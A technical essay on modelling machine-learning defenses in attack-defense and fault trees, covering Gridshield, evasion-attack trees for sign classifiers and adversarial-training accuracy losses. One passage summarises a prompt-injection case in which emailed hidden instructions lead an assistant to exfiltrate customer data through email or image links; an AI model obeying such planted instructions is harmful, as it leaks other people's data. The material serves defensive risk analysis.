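Gridshield is a real design in which switching on a defense creates cut sets. It is a last line of defense for a power grid that charges many electric cars. A sender monitors the load on a critical part of the grid and broadcasts a message over a local radio network when it gets too high. Receivers inside the chargers then reduce the charging power. Gridshield works alongside fuses and the load management system that usually comes with the chargers.

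Soltani and colleagues drew the tree with experts from several fields. The top event is an overloaded grid component, and the two defenses are Gridshield itself and a sanity check on sensor readings. Their cut sets are for four receivers, three of which have to fail before the failure matters.

| Defenses that are on | Cut sets with 1 event | With 2 events | With 3 events | With 4 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
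| None | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sanity check | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gridshield | 5 | 0 | 32 | 76 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 32 | 76 |

A cut set with one event is a single point of failure. Gridshield reduces these from twelve to five, but only one of the five was among the original twelve. Gridshield adds the other four: a physical attack on a sensor, a software bug, a human error and an insider attack. With both defenses on, the only single points of failure left are three that Gridshield added: the bug, the human error and the insider attack.

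The sanity check only adds a member to existing cut sets. Three single points of failure each become a pair, because the check now has to fail as well.

According to the Gridshield table, the sensor attack causes an overload by itself only if Gridshield is on. A defeated Gridshield is therefore worse than none, because it can interfere wrongly. An attack-defense tree that treats a defeated defense like no defense would miss this. Nigam and colleagues give a similar example from cars. A voter compares several sensors before it allows an airbag to inflate, which protects against one faulty signal, but an attacker who tampers with the voter can cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

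The 108 larger cut sets come from the receivers. There are four ways to choose which three of them fail. Each can fail through jamming or an accidental fault, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations per choice and 4 × 8 = 32 cut sets. A receiver can also fail if an attacker sends malicious commands and the receiver has a further fault. Including this third way gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations per choice, of which 19 involve the malicious commands, so there are 4 × 19 = 76 more cut sets. These 76 have four members because the attack counts as a separate event.

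The count of 108 new cut sets is a poor measure of how easily the system fails. If only two of the four receivers had to fail, the system would be easier to bring down, yet the same formulas would give only 54 new cut sets. Soltani and colleagues conclude that cut sets of this size make failure very unlikely, which is convincing if the events in a set are independent. But they also explain that a sender that cannot transmit appears in the tree as jamming at every receiver. Three events in a cut set can then have one cause, just as a part and its spare can fail from the same manufacturing defect.

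Soltani and colleagues call Gridshield's effect "a bit more mixed" when judged by the experts' ratings of probability and effort. Gridshield removes three high-probability single points of failure that need no attacker. But it raises the number of low-effort attacks that are enough by themselves from one to two. When the sanity check is also on, one of those two attacks needs an unlikely accident to succeed.

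However, the table and the text contradict each other about the insider attack. The table lists it as a single point of failure. According to the text, it causes an overload only if the load management system malfunctions at the same time and there is overproduction. Elsewhere, the text gives a simultaneous failure of load management as a requirement whenever Gridshield does not intervene correctly. If the text is right, at least some of the new single points of failure belong in larger cut sets, and the table overstates the harm from Gridshield.

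Either way, the tree influenced the designers' choice between receivers that someone must visit to update and receivers that accept updates remotely. Local updates would remove the insider attack from the tree, but the designers chose remote access, with extra controls and monitoring, because it makes maintenance easier. The bug and the human error occur in both designs, so the designers gave priority to measures such as reviewing the sender's code.

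### The satellite tree lists no such cut set

The tree for satellite ground stations has eight defenses, compared with two in Gridshield's, but Soltani and colleagues' list of its 22 cut sets includes no failure that a defense creates. Defenses eliminate 16 of the cut sets, and segmentation alone accounts for ten of those.

This doesn't show that the defenses are harmless, because the format has no row for a cut set like {L}. The top event is that the ground station fails to send commands or receive data reliably. If an operator has lost a phone, multi-factor authentication, one of the eight defenses, could cause this failure by locking them out as a satellite passes overhead. Kolb and colleagues mention a comparable case in hospitals, where passwords protect patients' records but get in the way during emergencies.

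An analyst could check whether each defense could cause the top event while working as designed, while broken, or while under an attacker's control. Gridshield's new cut sets all come from a defense that is broken or under attack, while the false alarm in L comes from a detector that is working as designed.

### Three ways to draw the harm

The failure can be modeled as *a new leaf under an AND gate with the defense*, which is the D ∧ L of the formula. This suits an event that cannot happen without the defense, such as a false alarm from a car's detector or a bug in a Gridshield sender. The harm then appears in the cut sets, where an analyst can see it without any probabilities.

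Adversarial training can raise the probability of an existing leaf. A model can misread an ordinary sign with or without the training, so a new leaf for that event would duplicate one already in the tree. Kolb and colleagues describe how to represent the change in probability in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on other events. In the door example, locking the door raises the probability of being trapped and lowers the probability of a burglary. Splitting a tree's leaf into one for the ordinary model and one for the hardened model has the same effect.

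The choice between these two drawings depends partly on the data. Suppose the ordinary model misreads 20 of 1,000 ordinary signs and the hardened model misreads 30. The hardened model might make the same 20 mistakes and 10 new ones. Or it might correct 15 of the 20, repeat the other 5 and make 25 new ones. The formula with N and L fits the first case but not the second, because it has no leaf for mistakes that the defense corrects. The second case needs one more part, O ∧ ¬D, where O is an ordinary mistake that only the undefended model makes. To fill in all of these leaves, an analyst needs both models' results for each sign. An analyst who has only the two totals should change the probability on the existing leaf instead.

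*A second top event* is right if the defense causes a different kind of accident from the one it prevents. If the car brakes hard whenever the detector raises an alarm, a false alarm belongs in the tree for needless braking. If the car relies on its map instead, a false alarm can make it miss a new sign that the map doesn't show, or brake needlessly for a removed sign that the map still shows. The same detector then needs an added fault branch in each tree. D must have the same setting in both trees, since the detector cannot be on for one and off for the other.

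Gridshield would benefit from a second top event too. Soltani and colleagues mention that an insider might shut the chargers off, which would leave drivers with empty batteries without damaging the grid. Their tree models overload, so it doesn't include this harm.

It would be possible to put both accidents under one OR gate and call the result "something goes wrong". But then a missed sign and a needless stop count as the same event, and an analyst cannot see that a defense has exchanged one for the other. Kolb and colleagues make this criticism of trees that merge accidents and attacks without keeping them apart. They suggest giving a bow-tie diagram two central events, one for safety and one for security. (A bow tie has a fault tree on the left for the causes of an unwanted event and branches on the right for its consequences.)

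### Is lost accuracy a fault?

A safety engineer might not call a model's lower accuracy a fault, because nothing has broken and the software is running as the carmaker built it. The car industry has a separate standard for this situation, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. Its term for an incomplete specification, or for a component whose performance is too limited for some conditions, is "functional insufficiency". A triggering condition, such as low sun behind a sign, turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

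The distinction is useful, but a fault tree can still include such errors. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* stresses that events pass through the gates, and an event causes the one above it because the analyst has defined it that way. A misread sign is an event that affects the brakes, whatever its origin. There is also a precedent for including systems that work badly without having failed. In *On the use of non-coherent fault trees in safety and security studies*, Contini, Cojazzi and Renda (2008) consider degraded working states important enough to be top events.

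The loss of accuracy cannot itself be a leaf, because a leaf is an event that happens at a particular moment, such as "the model misreads this sign." "Nominal accuracy falls from 98% to 97%" is a comparison of two models across many pictures. So the analyst first has to translate the percentage into events, separately for each of the car's two trees.

The objection also affects how probabilities are combined, because a model's failures are correlated. A model that misreads a sign in low sun will tend to misread it again the next evening, and so will the same model in every other car. A worn-out pump, by contrast, fails at a random moment, and the pump next to it usually keeps going. The probability on the leaf describes how often cars encounter the triggering condition. Multiplying it as if each car or picture were an independent trial would make repeated failures look far too rare.

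### A defense fixed at the factory

Another objection is that the NOT gate does not seem to make prime implicants necessary. If the carmaker decides on adversarial training before the car leaves the factory, D never changes on the road. Setting D to true turns the formula into N ∨ L, an ordinary coherent fault tree.

This is correct for a finished car. It also applies to every row of the Gridshield table, because once an analyst has fixed the defenses, only accidents and attack steps are left. An analyst who only wants to know how often this particular car will miss a sign should use the ordinary tree, which is simpler and which existing software can handle.

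But {N} and {L} look alike in that tree. Both are mistakes that the model makes on ordinary signs, and the diagram doesn't show that one of them would disappear if the carmaker installed the other model. The carmaker needs to know this before choosing a model, and so does anyone who later considers replacing it through a software update. The Gridshield designers faced a similar choice about remote access. They made it at design time, and they could discuss it properly because they knew which leaf came with which design.

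Because D is a choice, the analyst should calculate the tree once with D on and once with D off, using the same attacks and the same roads, and keep the leaf in the drawing to show where the two results differ. The analyst should not assign D a probability, even if the carmaker has not yet decided whether to use adversarial training. The isolation valve in the gas example does have a probability of failing, so the calculation there averages over both possibilities.

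## Entering a machine-learning defense as a measured change in attack success

An analyst calculating the car's trees with and without a defense needs a probability for each leaf in both cases. This is simple for a safety valve, which either closes or doesn't, whatever caused the leak. A machine-learning defense usually lowers the attacker's success rate without bringing it to zero, and the size of the change depends on the attack.

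According to *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024), adversarial training makes a driving model much stronger against known attacks. The paper does not settle how well the training works against new ones. Defensive distillation trains a model to react less to small changes in its input, but its protection against one kind of change often does not carry over to another, according to *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025).

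The trees of Copae and colleagues represent the defender's choice as a list of ones and zeros, with one digit for each defense. A 1 records that the carmaker has installed a defense, but it should not be read as "attack blocked". *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents (language models that can use tools), avoids this mistake by treating each pairing of an attack and a safeguard separately. It has 660 pairs and marks a pair "not evaluated" if nobody has tested that safeguard against that attack. A tree similarly needs an attack success rate for each tested pair and a visible gap for each untested one.

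### A tree built for evasion attacks

Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, designed an attack tree that takes measured error rates at its leaves. One of the systems they analysed recognises road signs, and the attacker wants it to misread a stop sign. From the top down, the tree has these nodes:

- The root is the attacker's goal.
- Attribute nodes sort attacks by the adversarial examples they use. An example can be physical (stickers) or digital (altered pixels between the camera and the model). The attacker can make it in one step or by repeated adjustment, and can use full knowledge of the model, a substitute model, or queries to the model itself.
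- A scenario node is one complete plan, such as the sticker attack. It has two children, and both have to succeed.
  - The first child lists the methods that could produce the adversarial example. One method that fools the model is enough.
  - The second child lists the conventional steps, all of which the attacker needs. For the stickers, these are getting information about the model and putting the stickers on the sign.

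The two lists are separate because their numbers come from different kinds of evidence. An analyst can run a method against the model and count the errors, but has to estimate the chance of a break-in from something like crime statistics.

Yamaguchi and Aoki also want analysts who know little about machine learning to be able to build such a tree. The analyst tabulates the attributes of known methods, writes scenarios until every method belongs to at least one, and then turns each scenario into a branch using a fixed pattern. For the road signs, this produced a tree of 68 nodes, with 9 leaves for methods and 23 for conventional steps.

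The attack probability works its way up from the leaves:

- Method: error rate × frequency, where "frequency" is a number between 0 and 1 for how readily attackers would use the method
- List of methods: the highest value on the list
- Conventional step: a probability that the analyst assigns
- List of conventional steps: the product of the values on the list
- Scenario: list of methods × list of conventional steps
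- Attribute node or root: w₁ × child 1 + w₂ × child 2 + ..., where each weight w says how often attackers take that route

Suppose a sticker method fools the model on 30 of 50 pictures. This gives an error rate of 0.6, the only measured number in this calculation. The method's code is only available as a research prototype, so it gets a frequency of 0.7, and multiplying the two gives 0.42. If getting the model's details has probability 0.1 and placing the stickers has probability 0.05, the scenario's probability is 0.42 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0021. The route through full knowledge of the model has a weight of 0.1, which reduces the result to 0.00021.

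A second calculation finds the fewest queries with which an attacker can succeed. Each leaf's value is the number of queries it needs. A scenario's value is the total for its conventional steps plus the value of the method that needs the fewest queries, and each node above takes the lowest value among its children. The calculation leaves out attacks with full knowledge of the model, since they need no queries. For the road signs, the minimum was 215 queries. The carmaker could use such a number to decide how many queries to allow before blocking an account.

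### Adversarial training made the total worse

Yamaguchi and Aoki tested defenses on a third system, a classifier for items of clothing, using 11 attack methods and 50 test images. They entered four defenses:

- For adversarial training, they attacked the retrained model and measured the error rates again.
- To make substitute models harder to train, they gave the attacker's substitute only half the data and measured again.
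- To make query access harder, they halved the probability of the step "query model access".
- For query restriction, they set a method's value to zero if it needed more queries than the minimum from the second calculation.

| Defense | Attack probability | Compared with no defense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | |
| Adversarial training | 1.58 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 times as high |
| Harder substitute training | 1.04 × 10⁻³ | almost the same |
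| Harder query access | 5.38 × 10⁻⁴ | about half |
| Query restriction | 2.79 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1/37 |
| Adversarial training and query restriction | 1.31 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1/80 |

Adversarial training on its own raised the figure by half, yet it belongs to the best combination because it had opposite effects on different attacks. It cut the error rate of most substitute-model attacks to zero and protected against attackers with full knowledge of the model. But in the scenario that was already the easiest, one of the query methods fooled the retrained model more often than it fooled the original.

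The published figures are enough to work out how much each part moved. Query restriction removes the query attacks and leaves the rest, so the difference between the rows with and without it is the contribution of the query attacks. In units of 10⁻⁵:

| | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Query attacks | 102.2 | 156.7 |
| All other attacks | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Total | 105 | 158 |

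Adversarial training halved the risk from the other attacks, but they made up less than 3% of the total risk. It also increased the risk from query attacks, by an amount about 37 times as large as that reduction. Once query restriction has removed the query attacks, adversarial training only reduces risk.

An analyst who measured each defense separately and multiplied the effects would overestimate the total for the pair. Training multiplies the total by 1.5 and restriction divides it by 37, which predicts about 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the two together, worse than restriction alone. The real value is less than a third of the prediction. A defense's effect on the total can't be carried over to a system with other defenses, so the rates have to be entered at the leaves, one for each attack.

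Yamaguchi and Aoki do not explain why the query method did better against the retrained model. Perhaps the training examples were too unlike the ones this method produces, which would fit the difficulty Brink and colleagues describe in choosing representative examples. With so few pictures, chance is another possible explanation, but not if the whole increase comes from SimBA, a query method that changes the picture in small random steps. SimBA scored 0.56 with 100 queries. If its frequency was 0.9, the value they gave to methods from a standard software library, it fooled the model on about 31 of the 50 pictures, and the true error rate could be anywhere from roughly 48% to 74%. To account for the whole increase, that rate must have risen to about 95%, well outside the range that chance in the choice of pictures would explain. The increase comes from one experiment on one kind of picture,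 so it would be rash to expect it of adversarial training in general.

The success rates of zero are less trustworthy, because a method that fools a model on none of 50 pictures could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%.

### An attacker who keeps to the same route

The tree models an attacker who picks the best method within a scenario but never switches to another scenario, because the weights at the attribute nodes are fixed. In trees that have all three scenarios, these weights are 0.1 for full knowledge of the model, 0.3 for a substitute and 0.6 for queries. They stay the same when a defense closes one of the routes.

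Suppose the three routes succeed with probability 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. The weighted sum is 0.001 + 0.006 + 0.03 = 0.037. If query restriction closes the third route, the sum falls to 0.007, a reduction of 81%. But an attacker who was using queries because they worked best will now train a substitute model, and their probability of success will fall from 0.05 to 0.02, a reduction of 60%.

Fixed weights are defensible as a description of many attackers with different skills, most of whom know only one method. That may be reasonable for pranksters targeting a clothing shop, but it is a poor model of a determined attacker. Fixed weights also overstate the value of any defense that closes a popular route but leaves a slightly worse one open.

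*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule in attack trees for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands, browse the web and send messages. In its example, a malicious customer emails the assistant hidden instructions to send out other customers' data. The attack succeeds only if the assistant obeys the instructions and the data gets out. Each of these objectives gets the likelihood of its easiest route, and the whole attack gets the lower of the two. Running the assistant's commands in a sandbox without network access closes one way out. The data can still leave by email, or inside the address of an image that a messaging app loads automatically, so the risk stays at 9, the top of the scale. Fixed weights would have shown a reduction from the sandbox alone. Under *MATRA*'s rule, the risk falls to 3 only when the operator also limits who can receive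 emails and cleans up links in the assistant's messages.

Allowing for route switching does not make adversarial training effective in the clothing experiment, because the query attack was already the easiest and the training made it easier. The exact weights also matter little. The weight on query attacks, relative to the other routes, would have to be about 37 times smaller before adversarial training alone lowered the total.

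Some of the other results depend heavily on judgment. Making query access harder halves the total because Yamaguchi and Aoki assumed that it halves the value of one step that nearly every important scenario contains. Query restriction does so well partly because they assumed that it never fails. The conventional steps all have values between 0.01 and 0.1, and the frequencies are 0.9 for methods in the software library and 0.7 for the rest. Because these inputs are guesses, the total is useless for forecasting how often attacks will succeed, but it can still help to compare defenses if their ranking stays the same when the analyst changes the guesses.

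The tree's root covers only successful attacks, and changing the inputs cannot fix that. The tree omits nominal accuracy, so a retrained model that constantly confused shirts with coats would get the same score as one that did not. It also omits false alarms. A shop uploading photographs of its whole autumn range could easily exceed a limit of 50 queries and have its account blocked, yet query restriction would still rank as the best single defense. Accounting for these harms requires adding a fault branch to the tree.

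### The bypass as a child of the defense

Yamaguchi and Aoki's tree has no node for a defense. They changed the leaves, recalculated, and compared the totals. An analyst can keep the measured rates and also show the defense as a countermeasure node, with the attacker's way around the defense as that node's child.

The detector in the car lowered the success rate of sticker attacks from 0.8 to 0.2, so it stopped three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Suppose that stickers redesigned to get past the detector succeed with probability 0.6. The child "the attacker redesigns the stickers" then has to defeat the detector in two thirds of the cases in which it would have worked:

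0.8 × (1 − ¾ × (1 − ⅔)) = 0.6

An attacker who knows about the detector will use the redesigned stickers, so the carmaker should plan with 0.6. The 0.2 applies to an attacker who does not know about the detector.

The second number must come from a separate test with an attack designed around the defense. Defenses tend to do worse than hoped in such tests. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) examined defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The defenses did less well against adaptive attacks and on a wider range of tasks than their inventors had reported. If a defense has only been tested against old attacks, the bypass child should stay in the tree with its value marked as unknown, because leaving it out would amount to setting that value to zero.

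An obvious way to bypass query restriction is to spread the queries over several accounts. If that always worked, the total for restriction combined with adversarial training would rise from 1.31 × 10⁻⁵, the best result in the experiment, to 1.58 × 10⁻³, which is worse than having no defense. If the bypass instead works with probability b, the total in units of 10⁻⁵ is 2.8 + 102.2b for the ordinary model and 1.3 + 156.7b for the adversarially trained one. The two are equal when b is a little under 3%. Above that, adding adversarial training when queries are already restricted makes the classifier easier to attack.

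In an attack-defense tree, a bypass can at most cancel the defense, so it can return the sticker attack's success rate only to 0.8. In the clothing experiment, the query method's success rate rose above its starting value, so modeling it requires the replaced leaves described earlier for adversarial training, with error rates measured separately for each attack method.

### Published trees for models and agents

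Several trees for language models have appeared since 2024, and they mostly rate defenses instead of measuring them. Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) comes closest to a standard attack-defense tree. It analyses a healthcare assistant with three trees, which cover interference with treatment, leaks of patient records and loss of access to records. A defense in these trees makes an attack step harder without removing it.

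They measure difficulty with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for rating software flaws. Its exploitability score is 8.22 multiplied by factors for the access an attacker needs, the complexity of the attack, the privileges required and whether a user has to do something. An undefended prompt injection scores 3.89. Paraphrasing the input before the model reads it raises the complexity from low to high, which lowers the score to 2.22. Also having a person approve important actions lowers it to 1.62.

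Complexity has only two levels, so a paraphraser that stopped one injection in ten would lower the score by 43%, the same as one that stopped nine in ten. Once complexity is high, a second guardrail of the same sort doesn't lower the score further. Anomaly alerts don't change the score, on the grounds that they don't make it harder for a single attack to succeed. This is reasonable for an alert that somebody reads the next morning. But the car's detector makes the car disregard a picture before acting on it, so a score that gave the detector no credit would be misleading.

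The scores do help in deciding which defenses to add first. An attacker has to reach the assistant's input and then inject the prompt, and the path's score is the lower of the scores for these two steps. Securing every way to reach the input lowers the path's score to 1.62. Adding human approval, which Nagaraja and Bahsi put at the highest of their four cost levels, does not lower it further. They still see a case for approval as a last resort. In a companion paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), they rate attacks on the same system by likelihood and impact.

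The trees in *MATRA* also rest on expert ratings, although Van hamme and colleagues suggest that results from test attacks could improve those ratings. Unlike the other trees, these include accidents. In one, a developer asks the assistant for a routine change to a database, and the assistant corrupts customers' bookings because it leaves out the condition that says which records to change. Giving the assistant read-only access lowers this risk from 6 to 3, but that figure covers only the damage prevented. Read-only access also stops the assistant from making the changes the developer wants, and the added fault branch would represent that failure.

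Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree*, attach a risk value to each node of attack trees for machine-learning systems. Their abstract mentions no defense nodes. Other work with a similar vocabulary deals with something else:

- In *ThreatForest* (2026), language models draw the attack trees and propose defenses, so the model is the analyst's tool and not the target.
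- *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (2025) includes intrusion detection that learns to recognise unknown attacks, but what it protects is the vehicle's network.
- *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) has a tree that classifies published attacks, most of them on perception. It has no gates and no attacker's goal at the root.

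None of these trees combines measured attack rates for a machine-learning defense with the failures the defense causes. Such a tree may exist elsewhere, perhaps among attack-fault trees for systems with machine-learning parts or in work on federated learning, where many devices train a model together.

The measurements are easier to find. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) reports that a guardrail lowered the risk score for one step in an agent's workflow by about 50%. The guardrail was an instruction not to display links or text unrelated to the user's question, and the test used a few attacks that try to make the agent display such content. The 50% reduction therefore applies only to the leaves for those attacks.

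*RATION* (2026), which limits what an agent may do according to measured risk, reports how often attacks succeed, how many of the user's tasks the agent completes during an attack, and how many it completes when there is none. The attack success rate belongs on the attack leaves. An analyst can find the net number of ordinary tasks lost to the defense by comparing how many the same agent completes with and without it when there is no attack, but would need the results for each task to see which failures are new.

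## Adversarial training and input preprocessing: lower accuracy on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training changes the model, and preprocessing changes the pictures given to it. Both defenses apply to every picture, whether or not there is an attack, so both can cause mistakes on signs that nobody has tampered with. Researchers have measured this loss of accuracy far more thoroughly for adversarial training than for preprocessing.

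### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make its average loss on the training pictures as small as possible. The loss is a score for how wrong an answer is. Adversarial training minimises a different average:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and L is the loss. Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make to a picture, and δ is one of them. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches Δ for the δ that gives the highest loss, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the changed picture.

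Δ usually contains every change that moves each colour value by at most ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common choice of ε is 8, a change people hardly notice. The fast gradient sign method quickly approximates the worst change by computing the gradient once and moving every colour value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A stronger but slower version takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Neither is certain to find the worst change, so a low loss in training does not prove that no attack would succeed.

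The choice of Δ matters for the car. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, distinguish masks, which change many pixels slightly, from patches, which change a few pixels heavily. Stickers are patches. A Δ that allows only a small change to each colour value includes masks but not patches, and nearly all the image measurements below come from masks.

### Why accuracy on ordinary pictures falls

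Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training improves accuracy on ordinary pictures when training pictures are scarce, especially with handwritten digits. One might expect this benefit, since adversarial training gives the model extra and unusually difficult examples. But as they added more training pictures, the benefit shrank and then became a loss.

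They explain the loss with a small mathematical example. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature matches the label with probability 0.95. Each weak feature leans towards the correct label by a tiny amount η, which is almost hidden by random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise. If η is 3/√d, the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, so it predicts the label better than the strong feature does.

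An attacker who can move every feature by 2η changes each lean from η to −η, so the average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always close to 1 or −1, so such a small change hardly affects it.

This tradeoff applies to every model. After the attack, an input labelled +1 has, with probability 0.95, a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An untouched input labelled −1 looks the same when its strong feature is wrong, which has probability 0.05. The model must give both inputs the same answer, so it can be right about the attacked one only by being wrong about the untouched one. The first case is 19 times as likely as the second, so each point of nominal accuracy that the model gives up can add at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A model with 99% nominal accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most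 76%.

The proof holds for data of this kind, which Tsipras and colleagues chose so that no model could be both accurate and robust. Stop signs may be different, because people read them accurately and are not fooled by faint changes to the pixels, which shows that a reader can be both. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle details that people ignore.

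Such details would also explain a pattern that *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found among 18 ImageNet classifiers. In the paper's fitted curve, the change an attacker must make to an image to fool the classifier shrinks by about half as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. A model that has learned to tell similar dog breeds apart has to react to small differences, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity.

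Another explanation is that the models have been too small. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) cite a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke. A model with about n parameters can fit n examples of d numbers each, but it needs at least n × d parameters to fit them smoothly, so that its output does not jump when the input changes slightly. If model size is the main cause, a carmaker can recover some of the lost accuracy with a larger model. But if Tsipras and colleagues are right about road signs, part of the loss will remain however large the model is.

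### The gap in 2026

The public leaderboard RobustBench lists nominal and robust accuracy for image classifiers. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. The paper *RobustBench* explains that the leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, to discourage defenses that work against AutoAttack but few other attacks.

RobustBench doesn't show how accurate a model would have been without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that figure for 186 models on the leaderboard. The table combines leading pairs of accuracies with Bunzel's average accuracy losses relative to ordinary models of identical architecture.

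| Benchmark | Largest change to a colour value | Nominal accuracy of a leading model | Its robust accuracy | Average loss of nominal accuracy among robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 8 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 8 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

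The ImageNet pair comes from Bunzel and rests on AutoAttack alone, so an adaptive attack might lower the second figure.

Bunzel gives more prominence to a comparison with the best ordinary model of any architecture, which raises the average losses to 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points. These larger figures combine the effect of the training with the effect of a weaker architecture, so they are relevant only to a carmaker who would otherwise install the best ordinary model.

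The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models narrowed between 2019 and 2024. Among ImageNet models published in 2019, the average robust model was 25 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of the time. For 2024, the difference was just under 14 points. On CIFAR-10, it fell from about 12 points to 8 over the same period. The leaderboard has no models newer than 2024.

More data accounts for some of the improvement. The leading CIFAR-10 model was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, and the CIFAR-100 model in the table, which RobustBench also ranks first, used 50 million. The ordinary models in Bunzel's comparison were trained without such additional data, so the comparison may understate how much accuracy a carmaker would lose by choosing adversarial training if it could give either model the same data. Another approach mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary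 one. MixedNUTS, a model of this type, comes closest to the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10, at 4.3 points below it. A few robust models are more accurate than the ordinary model Bunzel matched them with, but never by more than 0.4 points.

A developer can also choose how much accuracy to give up. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a training method with an adjustable margin. Raising the margin from 0.1 to 1.1 lowered nominal accuracy and raised robust accuracy in both networks tested on CIFAR-10. Because each margin produces a model with different nominal and robust accuracies, "adversarial training on" is an incomplete description of a countermeasure node. The analyst also has to state which model the carmaker would install.

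None of these figures can be assigned directly to the car's sticker leaf, because they come from masks applied to benchmark images by an attacker who can see inside the model. Separately, Meyers (2025) found in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform under real attacks.

### What robots did with the lost accuracy

A wrong label that only lowers the score in a benchmark may have no effect in a machine, or it may cause a crash. A few experiments have tested what happens.

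Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, used a four-wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network detects gestures in the camera picture that start or stop the robot. They trained it on 1,825 pictures with three limits on the attacker, where a limit of 0 means ordinary training, and then tested each version in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask.

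| Limit ε in training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Misread gestures that changed what the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 18 |

The second and third versions misread far fewer gestures on the robot than the 9 and 35 expected if mistakes rose in proportion to the error rate on pictures. One reason is that many mistakes have no effect, such as an order to start when the robot is already moving. This supports counting events directly instead of converting a loss of accuracy into a leaf value. The counts are small, though, so the two versions that made two mistakes each might still differ in how often they make mistakes.

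Training the third version lowered its accuracy by 26 points and also produced almost no robustness, a problem that has little to do with robots. After training, it classified only 32.5% of the attacked training pictures correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among the three classes. Lechner and colleagues had retrained only the last few layers of the network, which may have limited what it could learn.

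A second network steered the robot using a laser scanner. Its training covered a region of dangerous inputs, such as all scans in which something stands less than 20 cm in front of the robot, instead of small changes around each training example. The network must never output "forward" for any input in that region, and the training method can prove that it does not. The ordinary network has no such guarantee, and an attacker could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm away.

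Lechner and colleagues tested three versions of the rule, each stricter than the last. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, while the networks with the rule completed five, four and none. The two milder versions failed only when the robot was moving forward, for instance in a narrow hallway, where a safe scan looks much like a forbidden one. In an attack-defense tree, the rule removes a collision branch and adds a branch in which the robot can't get through the hallway.

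They sort such mistakes into three types:

- A transient error is a wrong answer on one input when the answers on all similar inputs are right.
- A conditional error occurs throughout some set of conditions, such as near an obstacle, and not outside it.
- A systematic error affects every input.

They classify the gesture mistakes as transient because these occurred in all seven scenarios, and the steering mistakes as conditional. They also offer a proof that their training tends to cause conditional errors, but the central theorem shows only that the expected loss outside the protected regions is at least as high as the loss inside them. This does not by itself mean that training raised the loss outside. To compare a network before and after the training, they must also assume that examples far apart do not influence each other and that retraining alone changes little.

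The distinction between transient and conditional errors still matters for the car. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and the car brakes after three readings of "stop sign". A transient error spoils one picture, so the car brakes a tenth of a second later. A conditional error, such as misreading signs in low sun, can spoil every picture of the same sign. Two models with the same accuracy per picture can therefore miss very different numbers of signs. The robot did not require repeated readings, so a single misread gesture could start or stop it.

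### Larger models and a driving simulator

In 2022 Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested whether newer techniques had stopped adversarial training from lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs. They trained 456 models for three tasks. In one task, the network steered a simulated car using camera pictures, and leaving the road counted as a crash. The training pictures came from summer and winter, and most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 new runs in those seasons without a crash. None of the networks trained against an attacker allowed to make large changes drove safely, though a larger network and a vision transformer (which processes a picture as a sequence of small rectangular pieces) did better than the rest.

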